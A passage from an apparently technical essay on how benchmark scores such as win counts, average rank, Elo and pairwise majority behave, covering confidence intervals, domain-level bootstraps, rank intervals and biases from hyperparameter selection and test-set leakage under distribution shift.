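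### Dependence on the field

Removing A lifts B's fraction of best from 0 to 0.8, although no accuracy changes. Gould and Scott (2016) found the same reversal on 207 real least-squares problems in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*. The solver ma97 was the fastest on 59% of them and diag on 34%. A third solver, mi35, had the fewest wins, and its profile lay below the other two for every factor up to five. When they removed ma97 and redrew the profiles, mi35 beat diag for every factor up to ten, because it had often been second to ma97 and a profile compares each solver only with the fastest. Their remedy is to remove the leader, recompute and repeat until two methods remain.

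evaluma's documentation applies this check to the satellite networks. After the removal of the top network, a version of DINOv3 that had been joint fourth by wins moved to the top of the list.

Adding a method can distort the scores just as much. Suppose a researcher retrains A with trivial changes and gets a copy that is half a point better on the first two pairs and half a point worse on the others. A and its copy now win two pairs each, so A's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4. With three such copies, the four versions of A could win one pair each and tie with C at 0.2, although C is about 6 to 21 points behind on those pairs.

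If each setting is a voter and each method a candidate, the fraction of best is plurality voting, because it counts only first choices. Plurality voting is vulnerable to spoilers, candidates who cannot win but may take enough votes from a similar candidate for a third to win. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) traces the idea of treating benchmarks as a problem of combining preferences to 2012 work by Eugster and colleagues. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) includes plurality among eight voting rules for ranking language and video systems.

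Average rank uses the whole order of the methods on each pair. It is 1.4 for A, 2.0 for B and 2.6 for C, and B stays ahead of C if A is removed. But adding copies of a method can improve its standing under average rank, whereas in a plurality count copies take wins away from it. Suppose we add four copies of B, each slightly worse than B on every pair. On the first four pairs, they all fall between B and C, so the ranks of A and B don't change. On the fifth pair, they all fall between B and A, which pushes A from third place to seventh. A's average rank becomes 2.2 while B's stays at 2.0, so B overtakes A.

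Pairwise win rates don't fix this. A beats B on four of five pairs whichever other methods are included, but ranking many methods requires one number for each, usually its average win rate over all rivals. With the four copies included, A's average is still 0.8, while B's rises from 0.5 to 0.83 because B beats its copies every time. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, note that, without ties, the mean win rate produces the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for every place. Average rank is another form of the Borda count.

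Elo ratings come from chess and turn wins into a scale on which differences predict results. If i and j have ratings R_i and R_j, then

expected chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

A lead of 400 points therefore corresponds to odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance of winning. In chess, ratings change after every game, so the order of the games affects them. *Interpretable Meta-Score for Model Performance* (Gosiewska, Woźnica and Biecek, 2022) avoids this by fitting all ratings at once with a logistic regression, in which the difference between two ratings is the logarithm of the odds that one method beats the other.

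Elo adds little to the ranking on a complete benchmark. In the best joint fit, each method's expected number of wins equals its actual number, and the expected number rises with the rating. If all methods meet equally often, they therefore rank by total wins, as they do under the mean win rate, and four copies of B would lift B above A here too. Tschalzev and colleagues likewise found that Elo, average rank and win rate ordered the models on TabArena almost identically. Elo also ignores margins, since a win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by thirty.

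The ratings also depend on which methods are compared. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) compares four versions of a model for tabular data, reports ratings of 1115.6, 1093.1, 969.0 and 822.3, and warns against comparing them with ratings from the full benchmark. The four ratings average exactly 1000, so the best version's 1115.6 only places it above the average of the four versions. On the TabArena leaderboard, by contrast, 1000 is the rating of a random forest with default settings.

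Pairwise majority, by contrast, ranks A above B if A does better in more than half of the settings, regardless of how any third method does. But it may not produce a ranking. If three datasets order three methods as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each on two of the three datasets. Gordienko and colleagues checked two large language-model benchmarks, one with 22 models and one with 4,507, and in both a single model beat every other by majority, so such cycles may be rare at the top. In the invented table, A would beat every other method by majority despite its collapse.

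Rofin and colleagues measured how much the different rules depend on the field. They started a leaderboard with two random systems, added the others one at a time in random order, and counted how often a newcomer changed the order of the first two. On GLUE, a language benchmark with 30 systems, they found the following averages over 50 repetitions:

| Rule | Changes caused by newcomers | Tied systems in the full ranking |
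| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score | 0 | 1 |
| Copeland (rivals beaten by majority minus rivals lost to) | 2.76 | 6 |
| Plurality (count of wins) | 5.26 | 25 |
| Borda (same order as average rank) | 7.96 | 0 |
| Dowdall (1 for first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on) | 9.10 | 0 |

By this measure, average rank is more sensitive than a count of wins to which systems are compared. This is partly because the count leaves many systems tied, mostly with few or no wins, and two systems with no wins stay tied when others are added. Only the mean is completely unaffected by adding systems, because it uses the scores themselves and not their order.

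The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, any rule that always turns voters' rankings into one consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two candidates without regard to the others must copy one voter. In a benchmark, the datasets are the voters and the methods are the candidates, so such a rule would rank the methods by a single dataset. Researchers have to give up one of these requirements to combine rankings from several datasets.

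HELM, a suite of tests for language models, first ranked models by mean win rate because its tests used different metrics. Gordienko and colleagues report that a 2025 version switched to the mean score, partly because win rates depended on the set of models and partly because small changes in scores could shift them. However, they also give a reason to keep the mean win rate, which is that it is hard to rig. They calculated how many of the 57 subjects in the MMLU test a developer would have to include in a model's training to put it first, assuming that the model then gets full marks on those subjects. For the median model, the number was 16 under the mean score, 29 under pairwise majority and 44.5 under the mean win rate.

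They did not test plurality, but it should be easy to rig when many methods compete. If the leading method wins in only 10% of the settings, a rival needs to win in just over 10% to overtake it.

### Unequal numbers of tries

A researcher can stop copies from splitting the wins by merging A and its copies into one method and counting the best of them in each setting. But the merged method then gets several tries in each setting while its rivals get one. In the earlier example, one of two equally good methods won 80% of the time because it had 20 independent configurations and the other had five. In general, a method with k such configurations wins an expected share of k/(k + m) against an equally good method with m. If the 25 configurations in the example were entered as separate methods, each would have an expected score of 0.04. Extra configurations therefore lower a method's score when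 they are entered separately and raise it when they are merged.

The size of the effect depends only on the numbers of tries, however much the configurations differ. For scores that follow a bell curve, the best of 20 lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five lies 1.16 above it. If configurations vary with a standard deviation of a tenth of a point, the extra tries raise the best score by an average of 0.07 points, which no user would notice, but the method with 20 tries still wins 80% of the settings. Average regret would show how small the difference is, because both methods' values would be tiny.

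Real configurations are not independent draws. If the 20 are five configurations with trivial variations, the share of wins falls back towards one half. The calculation also assumes that the researcher picks the best configuration by its test score. In TabArena, Erickson and colleagues tried a default and 200 random configurations for most models. They tried only the default for TabICL and TabDPT, whose developers had not specified any tuning. But they picked configurations by cross-validation on the training data, so 201 tries help a model only as far as validation results carry over to the test data. In TabArena they should mostly carry over, because its datasets have no distribution shift. Tschalzev and colleagues found that tuning improved the tunable models on the majority of datasets.

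Giving each method the same number of tries can also be unfair. A method that works well untuned has an advantage for its users, which a comparison at 200 tries each hides. Reporting the fraction of best at several budgets, such as one, five and 20 tries, would show whether a method's lead comes from the method or from the search.

### Twenty similar shifts and one different one

A count of wins weights every setting equally, so the choice of settings can decide the result. Suppose a study tests two methods on photographs at twenty levels of blur and on one set of sketches. If the first method wins at every level of blur and the second wins on the sketches, their fraction-of-best scores are 0.95 and 0.05, even though each method won on one of the two kinds of shift.

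Such repetition is common. Dolan and Moré's full test set has 68 problems, made up of 17 applications in four versions each, which differ in a parameter such as the number of grid points. They prove that changing the results on one problem moves a profile by at most 1/n, which is 1/68 here. But if a solver performs similarly on all four versions of an application, that application can move the profile by 4/68, or 1/17.

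Counting repeated splits as settings has a similar effect. In TabArena, datasets with fewer than 2,500 examples get 30 train-test splits and larger ones get nine, because small datasets give noisier results. *Thinking in Depth* reports 816 splits over the 51 datasets, which implies that 17 of the datasets are small. If each split counted as a setting, those 17 datasets would supply 510 of the 816 settings, so a third of the datasets would carry 62.5% of the weight. TabArena avoids this by averaging results over each dataset's splits before comparing models.

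Rofin and colleagues suggest two corrections. One gives each setting a weight of one divided by the size of its group, so that all groups count equally. The other ranks the methods within each group and then combines the groups' rankings. In the example with the photographs, either correction would produce a draw. Both still require someone to form the groups by judging which shifts are the same, such as whether blur and fog belong in one group or two.

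Mean scores, average ranks and performance profiles also give twenty similar settings twenty times the weight of one, so switching to them doesn't help. Worst-case scores are an exception, because repeating a setting exactly changes neither a method's lowest score nor its largest regret, though adding one unusual setting may change both.

### When a count of wins is the right score

A count of wins works even when metrics have different scales, so it can combine accuracies with correlations. Unlike a ratio or a regret, it stays the same if someone rescales a metric or replaces accuracy with its logarithm.

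The score also resists outliers. Suppose A's 40% came from a mistake in preparing the test images, and the correct figure is 71%. Correcting it raises A's mean from 66.8% to 73.0%, above B's 72.0%, but A's fraction of best stays at 0.8. The same property hides real collapses, so it is useful only when the bad result is an error.

Small changes in many settings can change the fraction of best sharply. If B gained 1.5 points on every pair, it would take four wins from A, so A's fraction of best would fall from 0.8 to 0 and B's would rise from 0 to 0.8. Dolan and Moré prove that if no performance ratio changes by more than ε, the area between the old and new profile curves is at most ε, so a whole profile cannot jump in this way. The theorem does not limit how much the curve's height can change at τ = 1, which is the only part that a count of wins uses.

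The count makes most sense for someone who wants peak performance and can check the results. Suppose a team has labelled target data, can train only two of the three methods, and will keep whichever does better. It should try A first, since A is the most likely to be the best, and then C, which wins where A doesn't. Either A or C is the best method on each of the five pairs, so B would add nothing. The score rewards a method for having a strength that no other method has.

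Tschalzev and colleagues argue that leaderboards should give this more attention. They call a model irreplaceable on a dataset if it has the lowest error and its lead over every other model is statistically significant. Nine of 27 models were irreplaceable on at least one dataset. RealMLP, which led TabArena when the benchmark came out, was irreplaceable on none and statistically tied with the best model on only two of the 51. CatBoost, which fails on many datasets, was irreplaceable on some. They don't propose replacing the usual scores. They advise practitioners to start with a model that rarely fails, then try models that are often among the best, and finally those with unusual strengths.

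That order is safer under distribution shift, where labelled target data are often missing. A team that trained A and C but had no labels from the fifth target could not see that A was only 40% accurate there, and might well keep A because it did well on the other targets. B is the better choice for such a team, even though its fraction of best is zero.

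## How far a count of wins can be trusted

Suppose a method has won 12 of 20 settings, so its fraction of best is 0.60. Someone choosing a method wants to know its chance of winning in the next setting, which nobody has tested yet. If the settings are independent draws from one process, the maximum-likelihood estimate of that chance is 0.60, and an approximate 95% interval is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 20) = 0.60 ± 0.21.

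The true chance could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.39 to 0.81. Halving the width takes four times as many settings, 80 instead of 20.

This formula, the Wald interval, is unreliable when a method wins almost never or almost always. For a method with no wins in 20 it gives 0 ± 0, as if a win were impossible. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, discuss the same problem for face-recognition systems that almost never make a mistake. They prefer the Wilson interval, which still gives a reasonable range near zero. It runs from 0 to 0.16 for no wins in 20, and from 0 to 0.43 for method B in the invented table, which has no wins in five.

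### Using second and third places

In *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, Painsky measures the total error in a count of wins by adding up, over all m methods, the gap between each method's share of wins and its true chance of winning. With n independent datasets, the expected total is at most √(m/n), whatever the true chances are. For five methods and 20 datasets this limit is 0.5, or 0.1 per method, but the expected total is about 0.35 if all five are equally likely to win. For the 179 classifiers and 121 datasets of the 2014 study, the limit is 1.22, compared with a largest possible total of 2. Painsky advises leaving out methods that are not serious contenders, because they only add noise.

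Painsky also argues that a count of wins wastes information, since a method that often comes second may well win next time. The proposed estimator gives some credit for lower places:

estimated chance of winning = w₁ × share of first places + w₂ × share of second places + w₃ × share of third places + …

The weights add up to 1, and a plain count of wins is the case w₁ = 1.

One way to set the weights is to choose them in advance to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case error. With only first and second places and n datasets, this gives w₁ = 1 − 1/(2n + 2). For 20 datasets w₁ is 0.976, so the result hardly differs from a count of wins. First place gets so much weight because a method might always come second, as B does in the invented table. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, B's estimated chance of winning would be 0.30, ahead of C's 0.26, although C has won a pair and B never has. If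 B really is always second, its true chance is 0. Painsky considers such a method very unlikely in practice.

The alternative is to learn the weights from the results. Painsky removes each dataset in turn, computes the estimates from the rest, and checks how much probability they gave to the removed dataset's winner. Painsky then keeps the weights that did best on average. Removing a dataset is necessary because choosing the weights that best fit the observed winners always puts all the weight on first places. Only the top three places count, and a lower place can't weigh more than a higher one.

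On TabZilla, a collection of 36 hard tabular datasets, the tree-based methods CatBoost and XGBoost tied at 26.7% of wins. XGBoost had 16 second places and CatBoost five. The learned weights were almost equal, and they put XGBoost ahead by 27.8% to 24.5%. To test such estimates, Painsky computed them on some datasets and scored them on the others by the average of −log(probability given to the actual winner), where lower is better:

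| Comparison | Count of wins | Learned weights | Borda count | Bradley-Terry (the model behind Elo) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabZilla | 1.86 | 1.78 | 1.91 | 1.97 |
| 51 classifiers from the Weka software | 3.34 | 3.32 | 3.46 | 3.51 |
| 20 models on 111 datasets | 2.45 | 2.42 | 2.59 | 2.72 |

The learned weights did best in all three comparisons, though on the Weka classifiers their gain over a count of wins was not significant at the 5% level. The gains were also small. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the actual winner on TabZilla rose from 15.6% to 16.9%. A plain count of wins beat both of the better-known ranking methods each time, which supports using it to forecast the winner. None of the three comparisons was designed to test distribution shift.

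Sometimes it is enough to know which methods could still be the most likely winner. In *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm*, Painsky gives a rule for large samples. It keeps every method whose share of wins is within 2 × 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the leader's, where p is the leader's share and n is the number of comparisons. If the leader wins 12 of 20, the margin is 0.43, so a rival with four wins stays in and one with three drops out. Painsky applied a stricter rule for small samples to the 36 classifiers written in R. It left two candidates that both combine many simple classifiers, random forest with 25.6% of the wins and AdaBoost with 13.7%. On TabZilla, the stricter rule eliminated no methods.

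### Twelve pairs, four domains

Source-target pairs are not independent. Each of the 12 ordered pairs in PACS shares a domain with nine of the other 11. If the sketches happen to suit one method, that method gains on all three pairs with sketches as the target, and perhaps on the three with sketches as the source.

In the extreme case, the target alone decides the winner. A method that wins on three of the four targets then wins nine of the 12 pairs. Treating the pairs as independent gives a Wilson interval of 0.47 to 0.91. But the table contains only four separate results, each repeated three times, and the interval for three wins in four is 0.30 to 0.95. Leave-one-domain-out evaluation has a similar problem, because with four domains any two training sets share two of their three source domains.

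Researchers who study pairs of countries have long known about this. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, give the example of a country whose new leader may change its relations with every other country. An analysis that treats each changed relation as separate evidence counts one event many times. In their simulations, standard errors that ignored the overlap grossly understated the uncertainty. Their correction was reliable with about 50 to 100 units, but common image benchmarks have four to six domains.

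Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2019) show in *Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays* that precision generally grows with the square root of the number of units, not of the number of pairs. The truth-probe study's 306 pairs come from 18 datasets, so its precision may be closer to that of 18 independent results than of 306.

Extra seeds or configurations add no new domains. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show a similar effect with 15 language models on the MMLU test. Each model answered 100 questions in each of 57 subjects, under 100 different wordings of the prompt, for 570,000 answers per model. When every answer was treated as an independent unit, each model had a distinct rank. When the subjects were the units, the models' possible ranks overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. The models separated again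 when the units were the 100 prompt wordings, or only 57 of them, so the number of units did not explain the difference. The models' order barely depended on the wording but varied a lot between subjects. Extra wordings therefore made the ranking more precise for these 57 subjects but added almost no information about how the models would rank on a new subject.

A study can report uncertainty from both the choice of tasks and the variation between runs. For example, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, runs each of its 100 tasks five times. Its headline interval uses the variation between tasks. A separate run-to-run interval uses the variation between five complete passes through the benchmark, and applies only to reruns of the same tasks.

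### Resampling domains instead of cells

A bootstrap estimates a score's uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and recalculating the score. The naive version resamples individual cells of the results table. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, calculates how much this can understate uncertainty when rows and columns have effects of their own. Suppose 20 sources and 20 targets make 400 cells, and source, target and chance contribute equally to the variation between cells. By Owen's formulas, the true standard error is then nearly four times the naive estimate. For Netflix's table of over 100 million film ratings, the naive bootstrap understates the part of the variance that comes from the films by a factor of about 56,000.

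Owen's alternative draws whole rows and whole columns and keeps the cells where they cross. It tends to overstate the variance slightly, but Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap gives the right variance for such tables, even for a simple mean.

If the same domains serve as both sources and targets, it makes more sense to draw the domains once and use every ordered pair among them. This is the vertex bootstrap, which Fogliato and colleagues tested on face recognition, where one person's photographs appear in many of the compared pairs. For PACS, the steps are:

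1. Draw four domains with replacement, for example photo, photo, sketch and cartoon.
2. List the 12 ordered pairs among the four draws. Where a domain meets its own copy, substitute a randomly chosen real pair.
3. Calculate each method's fraction of best on these 12 pairs.
4. Repeat several thousand times and report the middle 95% of the values.

Fogliato and colleagues found that this worked well unless the true rate was close to zero, where all the bootstraps they tested gave intervals that were too narrow. For a count of wins, this happens because a method with no wins has none in any resample. Drawing from four domains also gives only 35 different combinations, and just 9% of draws include all four. The resulting interval is crude, but it reflects the uncertainty better than one that treats the 12 pairs as independent.

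Resampling also gives the probability that a method is best overall, as the share of resamples in which it ranks first. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests of AI agents from records of their real use, resampled its 107 benchmarks 5,000 times and ranked nine language models by pass rate each time. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of the resamples. The next four models each had a 95% interval within ranks two to five, so their order in the published table is weak evidence of which is better.

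### Near-ties and repeated runs

When two methods are almost equal, random variation in training decides which one wins. Suppose one method is truly three points more accurate than another, and each method's accuracy is normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the same as the WILDS tumour detector's. The better method will win only about 63% of comparisons between single runs, and about 77% if each method's accuracy is averaged over five runs.

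Noise can also inflate the win count of an erratic method. If ten methods have the same average score but one varies three times as much as the others, it wins about 31% of the time instead of 10%. It also comes last as often as it wins, but a count of wins doesn't include last places.

With several runs of each method, a researcher can replace the full win in a setting with each method's probability of being best there. To estimate it, the researcher repeatedly draws runs at random and credits each method with the share of draws in which it leads. The result depends on whether the researcher compares single runs or averages. In the earlier example, one method scored 80, 80 and 50 against a rival that scored 75 every time. If the researcher draws one run of each, the erratic method leads with probability 0.67. If the researcher draws three runs with replacement and averages them, it leads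 only when all three are 80, which has a probability of 0.30. Three runs are too few to make either figure reliable, but even rough probabilities are better than a full win for a lead that another seed could reverse.

Neuhof and Benjamini found that in 27 of the 57 MMLU subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could have belonged in the top three. Each of these subjects would still add a win to some model's count. When they also required a lead of more than two percentage points, the models' possible ranks overlapped even when they treated each answer as a unit.

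### Predicting a method's rank on a new task

A user with one new task may want to know which places a method could take on it, rather than how often the method wins in the long run. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, construct an interval for these places. For each existing task, they test every pair of models for a significant difference. If three of 44 models are significantly better than a given model and ten are significantly worse, its true rank on that task lies between 4th and 34th. They then sort the lower and upper ends of these ranges separately across all tasks and trim a chosen share of the extremes. If the new task comes from the same distribution as the old ones, its range is equally likely to take any position among theirs, so the amount of trimming limits the chance that the interval misses the model's rank on the new task.

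They trimmed a quarter at each end and allowed a 5% error rate for the ranges on single tasks, which guarantees only 45% coverage. Coverage in simulations was higher, between 73% and 99% when the models were uncorrelated and had no ties. With the same 5% error rate, guaranteeing 90% coverage takes at least 39 tasks, and with four tasks even the full observed range guarantees only 55%.

Across TabArena's 44 models and 51 datasets, a tuned nearest-neighbour model had a higher Elo rating than five other models, but its rank interval placed it at the bottom with the other nearest-neighbour versions. The neural network RealMLP and CatBoost had identical intervals for different reasons, because RealMLP's rank was more certain on regression datasets and CatBoost's on datasets with more than two classes. On MMLU, Neuhof and Benjamini built intervals from 47 subjects and checked them on the other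 ten, where coverage met the 45% guarantee for every model. Adding tasks would not narrow such intervals much, because their width mainly reflects how much a model's rank varies from task to task.

### Shifts that nobody sampled

All these intervals depend on future settings resembling the tested ones. A bootstrap over domains can only resample the domains in the study, which researchers usually chose because labelled data were available. If those domains are photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the interval doesn't account for how results might differ on X-rays.

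The probes from layers 4 to 10 described earlier did well on plain factual statements but failed on negated ones. Testing them on fifty more collections of plain statements would have narrowed the interval around an excellent result without revealing that failure.

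## Why a configuration chosen on one split can mislead

A fraction-of-best score also depends on which configuration represents each method, and researchers often choose that configuration using a single split. They train a method with perhaps 20 configurations, rank the results on one split, and use the top configuration for every source-target pair in the study. Readers then take that configuration's results as the method's results.

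These invented accuracies show how that can reverse a verdict. Method X has two configurations, c1 and c2, and method Y has one.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X with c1 | 80 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| X with c2 | 75 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Y | 78 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

On pair 1, c1 beats c2 by 80 to 75, so a researcher who chooses on that pair uses c1 for all four. X then wins pair 1 and loses the other three by ten points each, which gives it a fraction of best of 0.25. Another researcher trains the same models but chooses separately for each pair, by average accuracy on the other three. c2 has the higher average every time, by 70 to 55 when the choice is for pair 1 and by 71.7 to 63.3 when it is for any of the others. This researcher therefore uses c2 throughout, and X wins three of the four pairs, for a fraction of best of 0.75.

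A configuration's score on the split used for choosing has three parts:

score on the split = true score on the target + mismatch + luck.

Mismatch is how much better the configuration does on data like the split's than on the target. Luck is the chance error from a limited number of examples and a particular training run. If luck is zero in the table, c1's 80 is 55 plus a mismatch of 25, and c2's 75 is 70 plus a mismatch of 5. c2 is 15 points better on the other three pairs, but c1 scores higher on the split because its mismatch is 20 points larger. If the mismatches were equal, c2 would score higher on the split too.

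Leakage is a separate problem that occurs when the researcher also reports the score on the split used to choose the configuration as a result. That score still reflects the mismatch and luck that helped the configuration get chosen.

### Luck

When a split measures 20 equally good configurations with independent errors, the highest score is on average 1.87 standard errors too high, or 1.87 points if the standard error is 1 point. At 80% accuracy, a validation set of 1,600 examples gives that standard error, and four times as many examples would halve the inflation. Configurations tested on the same examples share some of their sampling error, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

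A worse configuration can also win a single split by luck. Shen, Welch and Hughes-Oliver (2011), in *Efficient, Adaptive Cross-Validation for Tuning and Comparing Models*, tuned a neural network that searches for promising drug molecules. They tried nine configurations on 100 random splits and counted how many of the 60 active molecules, out of 4,275, were among the network's top 300. The three configurations with the strongest regularisation averaged fewer than 19, and the other six averaged between 28.7 and 31.4. One of these six found 26 on its worst split and 37 on its best. A single split is therefore enough to discard the three worst configurations, but it is a poor guide to the order of the rest. On one of the five splits the paper plots, the best score came from a configuration that ranked sixth over all 100 splits.

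Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that a longer search for hyperparameters can lead to a worse choice. They generated 1,000 small datasets of 64 examples each and trained kernel ridge regression, a classifier that judges a new case by its similarity to the training examples. An optimiser adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to reduce the cross-validation error, the average error over parts of the data held out in turn. The cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because the optimiser was by then fitting peculiarities of the sample.

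This affects some methods more than others. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of the classifier: a simple one with a single similarity setting for all input features, and a flexible one with a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one, so its best configuration is never worse. Yet the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the 13 datasets, and the flexible version did on only one. On a heart disease dataset, the flexible version had the better cross-validation score but a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple one. A method can therefore score worse in a comparison because its good configurations are hard to find.

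*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that over-fitting to the split used for selection is usually mild, but in about 10% of cases the chosen configuration generalised worse than the default or the first one tried. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) reports that there is no agreed solution, although one proposal is to use a different split for each evaluation.

The split also affects which method wins, even if the researcher tunes both methods properly each time. On 100 splits of one dataset, Cawley and Talbot found that a Gaussian process classifier beat kernel logistic regression on 64 and lost on 36. Their average performance did not differ significantly, but a study with one split could have reported either as the winner.

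### Mismatch

More validation data from the same source reduces the role of luck in choosing a configuration, but not the mismatch between that source and the data the model will later face. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained networks to recognise where someone is walking in a former mine from a smartphone's readings of the magnetic field. They tested 112 configurations on a random split of the same recordings, on a phone that supplied no training data, and on a new person carrying such a phone. Precision was the share of predictions of a location that were right, averaged over locations. Median precision was 0.99 on the random split, 0.80 on the new phone and 0.53 with the new person.

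The order of the configurations also changed. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) between the random split and the new phone was 0.33, and with the new person it was 0.30. This weak agreement came entirely from 16 configurations that failed on all three tests. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, the correlations were −0.56 and −0.65, so those with higher scores on that split tended to do worse under the shifts.

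Part of the cause was the phone's orientation. In a second mine, adding orientation to the inputs raised precision by a median of 0.01 on the random split but lowered it by 0.20 on a new phone and by 0.17 with a new person, probably because orientation depends on how each person carries the phone. Near-copies in the data also inflated scores on the random split. Each example was a window of up to 700 consecutive readings, and when the window moved forward one reading at a time, neighbouring examples shared up to 99.86% of their content. A random split puts many of these neighbours on either side of the divide between training and validation data, so a network can do well on validation by recognising examples nearly identical to those it trained on.

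Mismatch can even cause source validation to switch off the part of a method that handles the shift. *Adaptive Semi-supervised Learning for Cross-domain Sentiment Classification* (2018) describes a classifier of product reviews with two weights that control how much it learns from unlabelled target reviews. Tuning on source reviews would most likely set both weights to zero, because learning from target reviews doesn't improve accuracy on the source. The researchers therefore tuned the weights with labelled target data on one source-target pair, from electronics to books, and kept them fixed for all the others. This keeps the weights from being set to zero, but it assumes that weights that suit one pair suit the others, the same assumption that fails for c1.

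### Leakage

With c1, X wins only on pair 1, which the researcher used to choose c1. Without that pair, X wins on none of the other three pairs with c1 and on all three with c2, so leakage made the damage from mismatch look smaller than it was.

Leakage usually makes the chosen method look better than it is. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) lists several studies that tuned with labelled target data, some with one labelled example per class from a single pair.

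Leakage matters more when only some methods benefit from it. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks without distribution shift. Choosing the best of 30 configurations on the test set instead of on validation data raised a model's average test accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 points. When one model was tuned on the test set and the others were not, 18 of 40 models changed rank, but only two did when all of them were tuned on it, and the top model stayed the same on every benchmark.

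Cawley and Talbot found a less even effect from a common shortcut, in which researchers tune on the first five splits of a dataset and use the median value of each hyperparameter on all 100 splits. When kernel ridge regression and two other methods were properly tuned on every split, their average ranks were almost equal, between 1.92 and 2.08. When only kernel ridge regression used the shortcut, its average rank improved to 1.23 and it appeared significantly better than the others. Even when all three used the shortcut, kernel ridge regression benefited significantly more than the Gaussian process classifier on five of the 13 datasets.

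The shortcut still lowered the error in an experiment with entirely fresh test data, so reuse of test examples was not the only cause of the reduction. Taking the median of five choices averages out some of their luck, so the shortcut hides how unreliable a single choice would be and helps most where choices are least reliable. The models that Fregonara and colleagues compared on each benchmark had the same hyperparameters and the same number of tries, which may be why they all gained about equally. Under distribution shift, choosing on the target exploits luck and also removes the mismatch between the data used for choosing and the data used for testing, so a method that is sensitive to its configuration could gain much more than one that isn't.

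Test data can also leak in before the search begins. Yu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that researchers may use earlier test results to narrow the list of candidates. A later choice among those candidates may then seem free of leakage because it uses only source data, even though the list itself depends on test results. They recommend testing each trained model on several target domains, because it is harder to fit one configuration to several targets than to one. In one of their experiments, choosing on the test data raised average accuracy by 1.26 points when each of three domains had its own configuration, but by 0.72 points when all three shared one.

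### Selection rules and their assumptions

A selection rule turns validation results into a choice of configuration. These are the main ones:

| Rule | How it chooses | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled source validation | Highest score on held-back examples from all source domains together | Source and target are similar enough for the same configuration to suit both |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | Highest average score on source domains, each left out of training in turn | The target differs from the sources roughly as they differ from one another |
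| Oracle selection | Highest score on labelled target data | Labelled target data are available before the choice |
| One fixed configuration | The same configuration on every pair, taken from a default, one split or another dataset | One configuration suits every pair |

Pooled source validation needs only one trained model per configuration. Under covariate shift, when only the inputs change, a researcher can correct it by importance weighting. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that this method multiplies each validation example's error by how common such an input is in the target relative to the source. With enough data, the weighted average approaches the target error. The weighting requires unlabelled target data or other knowledge of the target's inputs, and it can't account for kinds of input that never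 occur in the source.

Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each source domain in turn, just as leave-one-domain-out evaluation holds out the target. If sketches are the target in PACS, the researcher trains each configuration three times, each time on two of the three source domains (photos, paintings and cartoons), and tests it on the third. The researcher then retrains the configuration with the highest average score on all three. This procedure resembles real use more closely, but it needs at least two source domains and, in this example, takes three times as much training. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* points out that it also judges configurations using models trained on two domains, although the final model will be trained on three.

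Its average also covers only three domains, so it may vary a lot depending on which domains are available. Cawley and Talbot argue that a selection criterion with a steady bias can pick better configurations than an unbiased but erratic one, because selection depends only on which configuration scores best. Pooled validation could therefore be the better rule even though it overstates accuracy on the target.

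Oracle selection needs a limit, because a researcher with unlimited access to labelled target data could train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed one check for each of an algorithm's 20 configurations, made only at the end of training. They note that oracle results can be too optimistic, because the selection uses target data, or too pessimistic, because the limit reduces the number of configurations. In the invented example, oracle selection would give c1 on pair 1 and c2 on the other pairs, and X would win all four.

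Using a fixed configuration takes the least compute. A researcher can avoid using the benchmark's own targets by picking the configuration that does best across the domains of a different dataset, an idea Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trace to Krueger and colleagues. How well this works depends on how closely the datasets are related.

### Nested selection

Nested selection keeps the choice of configuration separate from the final test:

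1. Set one target domain aside.
2. Choose a configuration for each method from the source domains alone, by a rule fixed in advance.
3. Train each method with its chosen configuration on the sources and test it once on the target.
4. Repeat for every target, and only then count the wins.

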